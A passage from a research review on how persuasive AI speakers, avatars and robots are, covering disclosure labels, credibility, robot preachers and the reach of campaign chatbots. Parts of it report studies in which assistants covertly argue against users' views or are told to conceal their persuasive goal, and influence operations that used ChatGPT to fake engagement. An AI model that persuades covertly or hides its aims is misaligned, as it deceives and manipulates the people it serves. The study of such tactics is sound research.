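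Robots' public appearances are poor evidence of persuasive skill. A person may have written the jokes or chosen the gestures, and people may watch simply because a robot is talking, or may dislike what they see. Baterna (2026), in *Live Hong Kong Concert Highlights How Creepy Humanoid Robots Really Are*, found the robot Sophia's performance of original songs unsettling. Audiences could also find a well-timed tear on a robot's face unsettling. Nobody seems to have measured whether a robot's speech changed its listeners' opinions.

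### What seeing a speaker adds

Hackenburg and colleagues measured AI's lead over expert persuaders in typed conversation, where facial expression played no part. If expression adds a great deal to persuasion, a skilled person could close much of that gap by speaking in person.

In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested what pictures and sound add to words. Using 72 persuasive political clips, they gave 7,609 Americans a video, a detailed transcript or no message. People who saw the video were more likely than those who read the transcript to believe that the events in it had happened, but their attitudes and intended behaviour changed only slightly more.

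The size of that advantage depends on the comparison. Going from transcript to video added about as much effect as going from no message to transcript, or less. If a transcript moves opinion by one point and video adds most of another, video nearly doubles the effect, but the total is still small. Political videos also have music, editing and scenery, so a speaker's face and hands can account for only part of the difference.

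However, the systematic review *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos* cites earlier findings that videos have smaller effects than text, possibly because readers have to imagine the scene while viewers can take it in with little effort.

A video's effect may depend more on who appears in it than on whether anyone does. In *More than scientists*, a study of videos about climate change, characteristics of the messenger accounted for more than 21 percent of the variation in how motivated a viewer felt from one video to the next. Older, attractive men filmed in nature were the most motivating. Simple measures of the wording, such as length and whether it concerned the future, accounted for only 3 percent. These measures capture little of an argument's quality, and feeling motivated is a weaker result than acting. Still, if appearance has this much influence,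 avatars have an advantage, because a campaign can choose any face for them.

Studies of gesture suggest that expression matters more. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Clarke, Cornelissen and Healey (2019) had an actor perform versions of the same business pitch and showed the films to investors. Gestures that depicted the product and how it worked made investors more interested in funding it, while figurative language made little difference. Many current systems replace these gestures with beats, which are movements that only keep time with the voice. An avatar limited to beats may miss the most persuasive part of gesture.

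Delivery also strongly affects how charismatic a speaker seems. Awamleh and Gardner (1999) found this when they varied a leader's delivery, including eye contact and gestures, along with the content of the speech. But the students were rating the leader, and how people rate a speaker often differs from how much the speaker changes their minds. The charismatic speech that made mail sorters more productive is better evidence that a speech can affect behaviour. However, charismatic speakers usually combine expressive delivery with vivid wording, so that result cannot show what the delivery contributed.

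In conversation, good listeners also use their faces to show attention. In *Listen for a Change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) tested whether attentive listening aids persuasion in video calls about unauthorised immigrants. They randomly varied whether the persuader told a persuasive story and whether the persuader listened attentively and without judgement. The stories changed attitudes for weeks. Attentive listening made people think better of the persuader but didn't increase persuasion. A warm, attentive face might therefore make an AI canvasser more pleasant to talk to without winning more people over.

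### The MIT avatar experiment

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), an MIT Media Lab experiment, is the closest test of AI with a visible body. The researchers assigned 576 Americans to one of six groups. Four groups each talked aloud about sustainable consumption with a different avatar: a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and a sixth had no conversation.

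Before and after, participants chose between two products at the same price, one with less packaging, in each of four categories, such as shampoo and fruit. They also answered questions about their environmental attitudes.

| Conversation partner | Extra low-packaging choices, out of 4 | Change in attitude, on a scale from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Greta Thunberg likeness | 0.61 | 0.22 |
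| Emma Watson likeness | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 |

Both columns show differences from the group that had no conversation. All four avatars reliably changed product choices, but only the whale reliably changed attitudes. None of the conversations affected support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information or the share of a study bonus that people pledged to a climate cause.

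The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the chatbot, because both played an ordinary person and had the same facts and similar instructions. On average, people who talked to the woman made 0.40 more low-packaging choices than those who typed to the chatbot.

The avatar's face may have had little to do with this result. The woman also had a synthetic voice, and people spoke to her instead of typing. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these differences. They created the characters as stylised images, partly to avoid the discomfort that an almost human face can cause, and their technical description mentions no gestures or changing expressions. The experiment therefore tested the effect of talking to a character, but hardly tested expressive delivery.

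The chatbot was also an unusually weak baseline. In the British experiments, AI changed opinions in typed chats by supplying a lot of information. The MIT chatbot had to keep its turns short and, apart from one comparison of packaging, give figures only when asked. These rules removed the main advantage of text. The avatars followed the same rules, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that an avatar would beat a chatbot free to write long, factual replies.

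About two months later, half the participants returned. The whale's group still made more low-packaging choices than the group with no conversation, by 0.66 out of 4, while the other avatars' groups no longer differed reliably from the no-conversation group. Some people had talked to their avatar again in the meantime. The whale did not reliably outperform the other avatars at that stage, so its apparently lasting effect needs another test.

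Earlier research on avatars is mixed as well. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite reviews that found no consistent advantage from them across tasks. In one immersive experiment, a visible body made an agent feel more present but didn't reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks. A system called Future You had similar effects whether people used it through text, voice or an avatar.

### Being in the same room

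The strongest evidence that physical presence helps persuasion comes from studies of requests. In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2017) had 45 people each ask ten strangers to fill in a survey, using the same script either face to face or by email. Asking in person was 34 times as effective. Much of that gap is probably due to how easy it is to ignore an email from a stranger, especially one that looks like a scam. But when Roghanizad and Bohns (2022) compared asking in person with video calls, phone calls and written messages, asking in person again worked best. Unread messages can't explain its advantage over video calls, because someone on a call has received the request.

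The likely reason is that people find it awkward to refuse someone standing in front of them. This would help a fundraiser at the door more than a speaker explaining pension policy, because the awkwardness affects what people agree to do and may not change their opinions. Professional canvassers could not use this pressure in the typed fundraising contest they lost to Claude.

A robot might benefit from the same awkwardness. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2011), a humanoid robot asked people to move books around an office and, oddly, to put some of them in the bin. People were more likely to bin the books when the robot was in the room than when they saw it over a live video link.

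Li (2015) reviewed 33 experiments in *The Benefit of Being Physically Present* and found that robots in the room were generally more persuasive, and made a better impression, than robots or characters on a screen. A real robot shown on a screen had no clear advantage over an animated character, which suggests that being in the same room matters more than having a physical body. However, the experiments are old and mostly involved one person doing a simple task with a robot. Audience members sitting far from the stage may feel little pressure from a robot speaker.

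### The experiment that is missing

None of this research compares the same speech delivered by a person, a robot, an avatar and a voice alone. To make that comparison, researchers could record the voice and motion-capture the movements of a trained speaker giving a ten-minute talk about a little-known policy. Some audiences would see the speaker give the talk live. Others would see a robot or a large on-screen avatar reproduce the recorded performance, or would only hear the voice through loudspeakers. A control audience would hear a talk on an unrelated subject. Everyone would rate the policy before the talk, immediately afterwards and a month later, and would have a chance to sign a petition.

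Because the words stay the same, each comparison isolates something different.

| Comparison | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Voice alone and the control talk | The words and the voice |
| Avatar and voice alone | A visible face and gestures |
| Robot and avatar | A physical body in the room |
| Live person and robot | Finer expression, and the knowledge that a living person is speaking |

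The last comparison mixes two causes. The researchers could measure the effect of finer expression separately by showing a film of the speaker on the same screen as the avatar. They could also compare the speaker's own gestures with gestures that software generated from the speech, using the avatar for both, to test whether the flaws raters notice in generated gestures affect persuasion.

Playing the same recording to everyone also isolates the effect of the body. In a live conversation, people may speak differently to an avatar than to a bare voice, and the AI system will then reply differently. Hamada and Gu point out that a live experiment measures everything the avatar changes, including the conversation itself. Their software can pair the same voice with an avatar whose mouth moves, a still avatar or no avatar, and would suit a follow-up with real conversations.

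The experiment would need a lot of people. Suppose that researchers want to detect a difference of two points on a 100-point scale, and that opinions after the talk vary with a standard deviation of 15 points once they have adjusted for the first rating. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, the standard formula gives:

> listeners per version = 2 × 2.8² × 15² ÷ 2² ≈ 880

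The 2.8 comes from the threshold and the 80 percent chance. People in the same audience hear each other laugh, cough and applaud, so their opinions are not independent. If just 2 percent of the variation in opinion comes from which audience a person sat in, using audiences of 50 multiplies the required number of listeners by 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98. Each version would need about 1,750 listeners in 35 audiences. The four versions and the control talk together would need 175 audiences and almost 9,000 people.

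A cheaper first study could leave out the robot and the live speaker and compare three versions: a film of the speaker, the avatar, and the voice on its own. About 880 people per version would be enough if they watched or listened alone at home. This would show how much a visible face and gestures add, but not the effects of the pressure of a shared room or the reactions of a crowd.

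## Credibility, sincerity and knowing the speaker is an AI

An audience might enjoy a flawless avatar but give its words less weight because they don't come from a living person. In short exchanges about public policy, telling people that they are hearing from an AI has had little effect on how much their opinions change. But worshippers donated less after hearing a robot preach, customers bought less when they knew the caller was a machine, and people valued sympathy less when they thought an AI had written it.

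### What a human speaker brings

The paramedic's speech about the ambulance station would lose much of its force if an AI system gave it. The system could truthfully report both response times, but not that it had driven in the valley for nineteen years or spent a night on Tom's kitchen floor. It also has no budget to give up, will never need an ambulance, and won't run into Tom's daughter at the supermarket.

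These differences matter because councillors can't check everything they hear. The paramedic has had years of driving in which to learn how long the journeys take. Neighbours would remember a false figure, so the paramedic has a reason to get it right. A local speaker will also live with the council's decision, which makes a hidden motive less likely. If the paramedic's distress is real, it is evidence of how bad the wait was. A councillor would therefore have a reason other than prejudice to trust the machine less, because the same words are weaker evidence when nobody with a track record or a stake in the decision vouches for them.

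*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) makes a similar argument about campaigning. Voters can take a canvasser's visit as a sign of real conviction and can hold the canvasser socially accountable for what they say.

### Costly signals

Anyone can claim to be sincere, so the claim proves little. According to the theory of costly signals, listeners should look for acts that a liar would find too expensive. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, borrow an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich: somebody says that a blue mushroom is safe, then eats it. Researchers call such acts credibility-enhancing displays. They work under this condition:

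> cost to an honest speaker < benefit of being believed < cost to a liar

Someone who says a mushroom is safe can eat it with almost no risk if they are telling the truth, but would be poisoned if they were lying. If an act is easy for everybody, liars will copy it.

Suppose parents think that only half of the head teachers who praise a school merger believe what they say. Almost any head teacher would say "I believe in this", whether or not it was true, so hearing it leaves the parents' estimate at 50 percent. Sending one's own child to the merged school is more informative. If 60 percent of sincere head teachers would do it but only 10 percent of insincere ones, the chance that a head teacher who does it is sincere becomes:

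> 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86 percent

This is evidence that the head teacher is sincere, but not that the merger is a good idea. A costly signal is therefore most useful when listeners doubt the speaker's motives, or when the question is about faith or values and they have no figures to check.

### What an AI can have, borrow or fake

An AI system can build a record of accuracy. In the puzzle experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who could check the answers came to rely on the accurate adviser. But that kind of record applies only to the system that produced it. A newer version may be less accurate, as happened with GPT-4o, and an operator can change a model's instructions without changing its name.

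An AI has no reputation or savings to lose in the way a person does, but the organisation using it can stake its own. A charity could publish its AI fundraiser's instructions and promise refunds if any figure proved false. That promise would cost an honest charity little and a dishonest one a lot, so it meets the condition for a costly signal. A union could similarly use its standing with its members to vouch for an AI speaker, though the AI would not share the consequences if members lost their jobs by following its advice.

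It is harder for an AI to gain credibility by showing feelings. A robot can shed tears on command, but it gives up nothing by doing so. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about celibacy, which can't demonstrate a robot's faith if the robot doesn't feel the sacrifice. An AI can also invent a personal history, as with the invented survivor on Reddit, but it may lose the credibility it gained when somebody checks.

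### Labels on policy arguments

If credibility depends on a human speaker, revealing that an AI wrote a message should make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024, they had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label.

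The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label reduced this shift by about one point compared with the human label and made almost no difference compared with no label. About 95 percent of the readers who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. However, the margin of error allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points compared with a human expert, almost a third of the effect. Older readers also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

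Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies and told GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsements. They suggest that people find such arguments credible whoever makes them, and expect that knowing the speaker is an AI would weaken personal, human-sounding appeals more. Earlier results were mixed. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert, though the experiment's ratings did not measure changes of opinion.

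*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested persuasion in live conversation. In July 2026, a campaign chatbot tried to persuade 1,500 British adults, each on one of 60 policy issues. It had instructions to use facts and evidence and to hide its persuasive goal.

| What participants saw | Rise in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
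| A prominent AI label | 13.1 |
| The AI label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

People learned almost nothing new from the label alone, because 98 to 99 percent of every group recognised that they had been talking to an AI. The experiment therefore can't show whether a human making the same case would have been more persuasive. But it raises doubts about a rule in the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, which requires companies to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI. Participants mostly knew that already, but they didn't know that the chatbot had instructions to argue for one side and conceal that it was doing so.

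Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the chatbot's goal, method and concealment together, so they can't tell which disclosure halved its effect. A chatbot that was open about its goal from the start might have lost less of its effect.

### Arguing back

Knowing that the speaker is an AI can even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

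Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to persuade a machine. Many participants in pilot studies thought an AI could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed. People might be less passive when defending a political party or religion than when discussing exercise.

People may also be less suspicious of an AI's motives. Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found that people were more open to opposing policy views when they thought an AI was presenting those views (Stanford University, 2025).

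This advantage shrinks if the AI seems to take sides. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to Americans who held a belief that most economists regard as mistaken, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians.

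The warning reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28 percent. Without it, 34 percent of participants completely reversed their view, compared with 22 percent of those who saw it. An AI model's comparison of the transcripts suggests that the warned participants wrote more and argued harder, rather than dismissing ChatGPT or losing interest.

People in the British experiment who learned about the campaign chatbot's instructions also reported arguing back more. Persuasion was greater where resistance was lower in all three sets of experiments, though none of them proves that resistance caused the difference. Source credibility therefore matters for AI systems too, and in political arguments listeners seem to care more about which side the speaker supports than about whether it is human.

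### Robot preachers

Religion is a harder test, because a preacher asks for faith and commitment that evidence alone can't justify. Jackson and colleagues began at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar delivers a 25-minute sermon. They surveyed 398 visitors who had heard either Mindar or a human preacher, gave each 1,000 yen and invited them to donate some of it to the temple.

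Of the visitors who heard Mindar, 68 percent donated, compared with 80 percent of those who heard a human preacher. Visitors also rated Mindar less credible, at 3.12 on a five-point scale compared with 3.51 for the human preacher. But the visitors had chosen which building to enter, and the sermons differed. Only 39 percent of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62 percent of the human preacher's. The difference in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier donations, but the two audiences may have differed in other ways.

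A second study at a Taoist temple in Singapore avoided some of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned each day a robot or human preacher, and both gave the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching*. Among the 239 visitors, those who came on robot days donated about 27 percent less and were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple. They also rated their preacher 1.15 points lower for credibility and the temple 0.80 points lower.

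This study is the best evidence that replacing a human speaker with a machine can weaken commitment, but it lasted only two weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected the result. A robot also sounds and moves differently from a priest, so it is hard to isolate the effect of knowing that it is a machine.

A third study avoided that difficulty by using written sermons. The readers were American Christians, according to Chicago Booth, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written the text and others that ChatGPT had. Readers who thought ChatGPT had written it reported less religious commitment. Jackson and colleagues suggest this is partly because people want religious leaders to have minds that can think and feel.

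### Sympathy and sales calls

People also value sympathy less when they think it comes from an AI. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written replies to their accounts of emotional experiences. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. They valued these supposedly human replies less if they suspected the person had used AI.

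Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the label brought almost no penalty when a reply showed that the writer understood the person's feelings, but it did when the reply claimed to share those feelings or to care about the person. Some participants chose to wait for a human to read their story, even though they would get no answer.

A better reply can outweigh this penalty. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that outside readers preferred AI replies to those of trained crisis responders. Readers also rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones when they knew the source. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people who could choose the source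 usually chose a human, but gave the AI's replies higher ratings when they chose it. A speaker needs people to choose to listen, so a preference for humans could hurt an AI even if its words were better.

Fundraising complicates the idea that AI can handle facts but not feelings. In the first of three experiments described in Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?*, Thomas Talhelm and colleagues asked people to donate some of 100 tokens, later converted into money, to a seriously ill girl. The appeal told her story in the first or third person, and readers knew whether the fundraiser was a human or an AI.

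| Fundraiser | First person ("I") | Third person ("she") |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 tokens | 44.8 tokens |
| Human | 50.2 tokens | 74.7 tokens |

The AI's better version raised nearly as much as the human's, and the gap could be due to chance. The researchers traced the pattern to readers' sympathy rather than to the fundraiser's credibility. Participants also rated the human fundraisers as more manipulative, even when the appeals were identical. An emotional appeal can therefore succeed even if the speaker has no feelings, at least when readers can picture the person in need. When the researchers replaced that person with an anonymous group, the choice of narrator no longer mattered.

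Disclosure has reduced persuasion more in sales calls. *Machines vs. Humans* (2019) describes a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Customers who didn't know they were talking to a chatbot bought as often as those who talked to proficient workers. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80 percent. Customers who were told became curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though those with experience of AI reacted less strongly.

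In a newer study, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), a voice chatbot called 11,000 Chinese truck drivers about freight orders. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced the response rate by only about 11 percent, and giving it human habits, such as filler words, offset some of the loss. The smaller drop may mean that people have grown used to AI. But the drivers also had a reason to listen, since the call might bring them work, so the two results are not directly comparable.

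### When the speaker's identity matters

These studies disagree partly because their speakers asked listeners to accept different kinds of claims. A statistic about drug imports is equally true whoever gives it, and listeners can check it. "I feel your loss" is a claim about the speaker, so it becomes doubtful if the speaker has no feelings. This explains why an AI label made little difference to policy messages or expressions of understanding but made claims to care less convincing. Talhelm's fundraisers fit this explanation too, because readers could sympathize with the girl without believing that the AI did.

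The speaker's relationship with the audience also matters. A congregation expects its priest to live by the sermon and to be there for the next funeral, while survey participants expect nothing from a chatbot once they close the page. In Kyoto, hearing the robot was associated with a large drop in donations among visitors who thought highly of human preachers, but with no clear difference among other visitors. AI may therefore be at its greatest disadvantage where human speakers have earned the most trust.

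People in experiments are also less free to leave. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required their participants to chat for at least two rounds, while a customer can end a sales call as soon as they learn the caller is an AI. Experiments like theirs could therefore greatly underestimate how much disclosure reduces an AI's persuasiveness in ordinary life.

Finally, people may agree with an AI after a single conversation without becoming loyal to its cause. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI conversations made people more likely to sign a petition, but signing takes a few minutes, while joining a party or congregation can mean years of effort. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them. Respondents were as willing to talk to an AI as to a person, but they found the AI approach less acceptable,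 thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future.

Those people were reacting to a description rather than a real conversation. Longer studies are rare, and the results of *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggest that repetition alone may achieve little. Because that persuasion was covert, the experiment doesn't show whether people would grow loyal to an AI that argued openly and proved reliable. It is plausible that AI can win people's agreement but not their loyalty, but the temple studies are the only strong evidence for this, and they measured commitment only just after the sermon.

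### Whether sincerity has to be real

An audience can respond to emotion without believing that it is real. An actor playing Hamlet can make people cry even though they know his own father wasn't murdered. But the audience doesn't have to rely on what Hamlet says. If the same actor posed as a patient in a charity appeal, donors who found out would feel cheated, however good the performance, because they had given money based on a false claim.

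A president who reads a ghostwritten speech can be sincere, even though listeners may know that somebody else chose the words, because the president adopts them and has to answer for them later. A politician could commit to an AI-written speech in the same way, by checking it, agreeing with it and accepting the blame if it turned out to be false. Jackson's study of written sermons doesn't rule this out, because it didn't test a priest who read ChatGPT's words and stood by them. But the suspicion that Rubin and colleagues found is a warning for anyone who uses AI to write a eulogy or an apology, because the effort of finding the words is part of what the speaker offers.

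When an AI speaks for itself, nobody adopts its words as their own unless an organisation does. Wenger and colleagues describe a related dispute about empathy. Some researchers call an AI's expressions of care fake, even deceptive, because they assume that it feels nothing. Others think it matters more whether the recipient feels cared for. The second group is probably right about the immediate effect of a speech, since listeners can respond only to the sincerity they perceive, which is what successful con artists depend on.

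Real sincerity matters more over time. A speaker who means a promise is more likely to keep it, and an audience that meets the speaker again can find out whether they did. An AI system could also earn trust by keeping its promises, provided its operator did not change it in the meantime. But this trust would not help a mourner who wants somebody to share their grief.

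## Winning an audience outside experiments

Public speakers have to get people to come, hold their attention and often persuade them to act together. Experiments that pay people to listen don't test these abilities, and outside such experiments, AI persuaders have struggled to find listeners. When campaigns and researchers invited Americans to talk to a political chatbot, only about one in a hundred did. Commentators disagree about whether AI lacks part of the skill of persuasion or whether campaigns have made little use of the technology so far.

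### Reach and skill

In the typed contests, Hackenburg and colleagues supplied the listeners for the debaters, canvassers and AI. That makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the ability to attract an audience, in which persuaders may differ enormously. A celebrity might argue worse than a champion debater but draw a much larger crowd.

Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics, who worked on those contests, argues that reach usually matters more than skill. The argument, set out in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, starts from a simple product:

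> minds changed = people reached × share of them persuaded

Suppose a dull video about a tram line reaches 100,000 people and persuades 1 percent of them, while a better one reaches only 10,000 but persuades 2 percent.

> dull video: 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 minds changed
>
> better video: 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 minds changed

If one video is twice as persuasive as another but a tenth as many people see it, it changes a fifth as many minds. Doubling the share of viewers persuaded has the same effect as doubling the audience. But widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

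AI's effect on opinion was about 1.7 times that of elite debaters, so a debater with twice as many listeners would have changed more minds. But a debater can hold only one typed conversation at a time, while a campaign can run thousands of copies of a model at once. The number of people willing to talk to the model then limits the campaign's reach.

### How many people accept an invitation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure that limit. They treat persuasion as two steps, first receiving a message and then accepting it. In their survey experiments, conversations with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet changed opinions about as much as a teacher's personal story on video or real campaign advertisements did.

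To test the first step, they bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. One ad, which offered no payment, cost about $200 and led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. Another offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two.

Campaigns have had similar results with text messages. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes a Wisconsin Supreme Court race in which the company Convos texted voters for a group aligned with the Democrats. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* gives figures from another company, Vector Political.

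| Invitation | Sent to | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 people | 73 | 0.9% |
| Convos texts in Wisconsin | More than 1 million voters | More than 10,000 | About 1% |
| Vector Political texts in 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8 to 1.2% |

The rows measure slightly different things. Vector Political's figure is a share of texts, and one voter may receive several. The company told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people reply, so it presumably doesn't count every reply as a conversation. Between 10 and 20 percent of those who reply exchange ten or more texts.

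Neither NPR nor KSL reports how many votes the conversations changed. Chen and colleagues assume that a chat has a lasting effect of five percentage points, based on their survey a month after the chats. If the Wisconsin conversations worked equally well, 10,000 of them would have won about 500 votes. Chris Taylor, the candidate they supported, won by a large margin, so the conversations almost certainly did not decide the race.

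The low response rates are a poor measure of AI's ability to attract listeners. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and AI takes over when somebody replies, so most voters who ignored the texts never saw any written by AI. Many are tired of campaign messages, including a woman in Ohio who said she sometimes gets five a day.

Telling people that outreach is meant to persuade them may put more of them off. In a study by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, Britons were less willing to take part in campaign outreach described as persuasive than in outreach described as informational. Americans showed no reliable drop in willingness, but people in both countries found persuasive outreach less acceptable.

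Chen and colleagues estimate that AI costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The comparison depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in ordinary life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts, whose median answer was 14 percent. They used the lowest answer, 1 percent, because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, but they did not reduce the chatbot's effect. With the median answer, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than AI.

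Newer models have improved at the second step, persuading people who are already in a conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed campaign advertisements. Better arguments lower the cost per persuaded voter, but they can't reach people who never start a conversation.

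### Persuasion inside a chatbot people already use

People come to AI chatbots for their own reasons, so an AI company doesn't have to recruit an audience. Some users already ask for political advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter named Taylor who was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral primary and asked Claude, which recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a field experiment on what a company could achieve by using a chatbot to persuade people covertly. The researchers built an assistant and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it, letting them choose what to talk about. For eight weeks in August and September 2026, one group's assistant argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject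 fitted naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them finished with a single openly persuasive chat about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the one open conversation (0.36). In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points, and the hidden persuasion by about one point, which could be due to chance.

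Part of the reason is that people seldom gave the assistant a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But even among people who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The assistant's remarks about basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open chat, which left little room for the facts that make AI persuasive in longer exchanges.

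Participants who received the hidden persuasion were also more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that used its assistant to argue more forcefully might change more minds per conversation but lose users, just as a preacher who turns every sermon into a campaign speech may lose part of the congregation.

The researchers gave the model restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company might achieve larger effects. But they chose a subject that few people have firm opinions about, and they would expect smaller effects in a heated election.

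Few people talk to chatbots about elections. The same paper cites figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Even a small share can amount to many conversations, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. The researchers expect people who bring up politics to be unusually engaged and hard to persuade. That may be true of most of them, but someone like Taylor, who asks because she can't decide, is easier to persuade.

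### The dispute over real influence

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI beats experts at persuasion in studies but finds no sign of comparable influence outside them. The essay's main example is the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of the spending. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have done better than their polls if the advertisements had worked. But the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

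This is weak evidence about AI's persuasive ability. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and October polls could already have included voters persuaded by them in September. Polls are also wrong for many other reasons. The advertisements also used AI differently from the conversations in which it beat human experts. KSL describes one in which the Republican senator John Cornyn appears to dance with a Democratic candidate. In another, a Republican committee tried to embarrass the Democrat James Talarico by showing voters an AI-made likeness of him reading out his own old social media posts.

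Tadepalli's evidence on text messages is more relevant. In one campaign, 1.7 percent of the voters approached replied to the chatbots, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli considers this far from powerful. But an hour is a long time to spend with a campaign, so the chatbots may have been good at keeping the attention of the people who replied.

Covert propaganda has also failed to find an audience. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations it covered scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

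Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, explains the gap by saying that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, and that it is harder to get someone's attention or change a view they already hold. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots outside experiments.

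The dispute is partly about what counts as persuasion. Linch places AI between the average person and the average professional, using a definition that includes capturing attention, building relationships and influencing whole populations. By that definition, an AI that persuades everyone who is paid to talk to it but attracts no audience has only part of the skill.

One reply is that campaigns have only started to use AI for conversation. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and wanted more than 100 in 2026, but by July it had reached about half that target. In April, a Republican operative said AI agents that phone voters were still to come, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), and many Democrats were wary of the technology. Some candidates have since overcome their doubts. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered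 by AI* (2026) that he was "pretty against AI", yet his team was using chatbots to text voters. If only a few dozen campaigns use a tool, it will hardly affect national results, however well it works.

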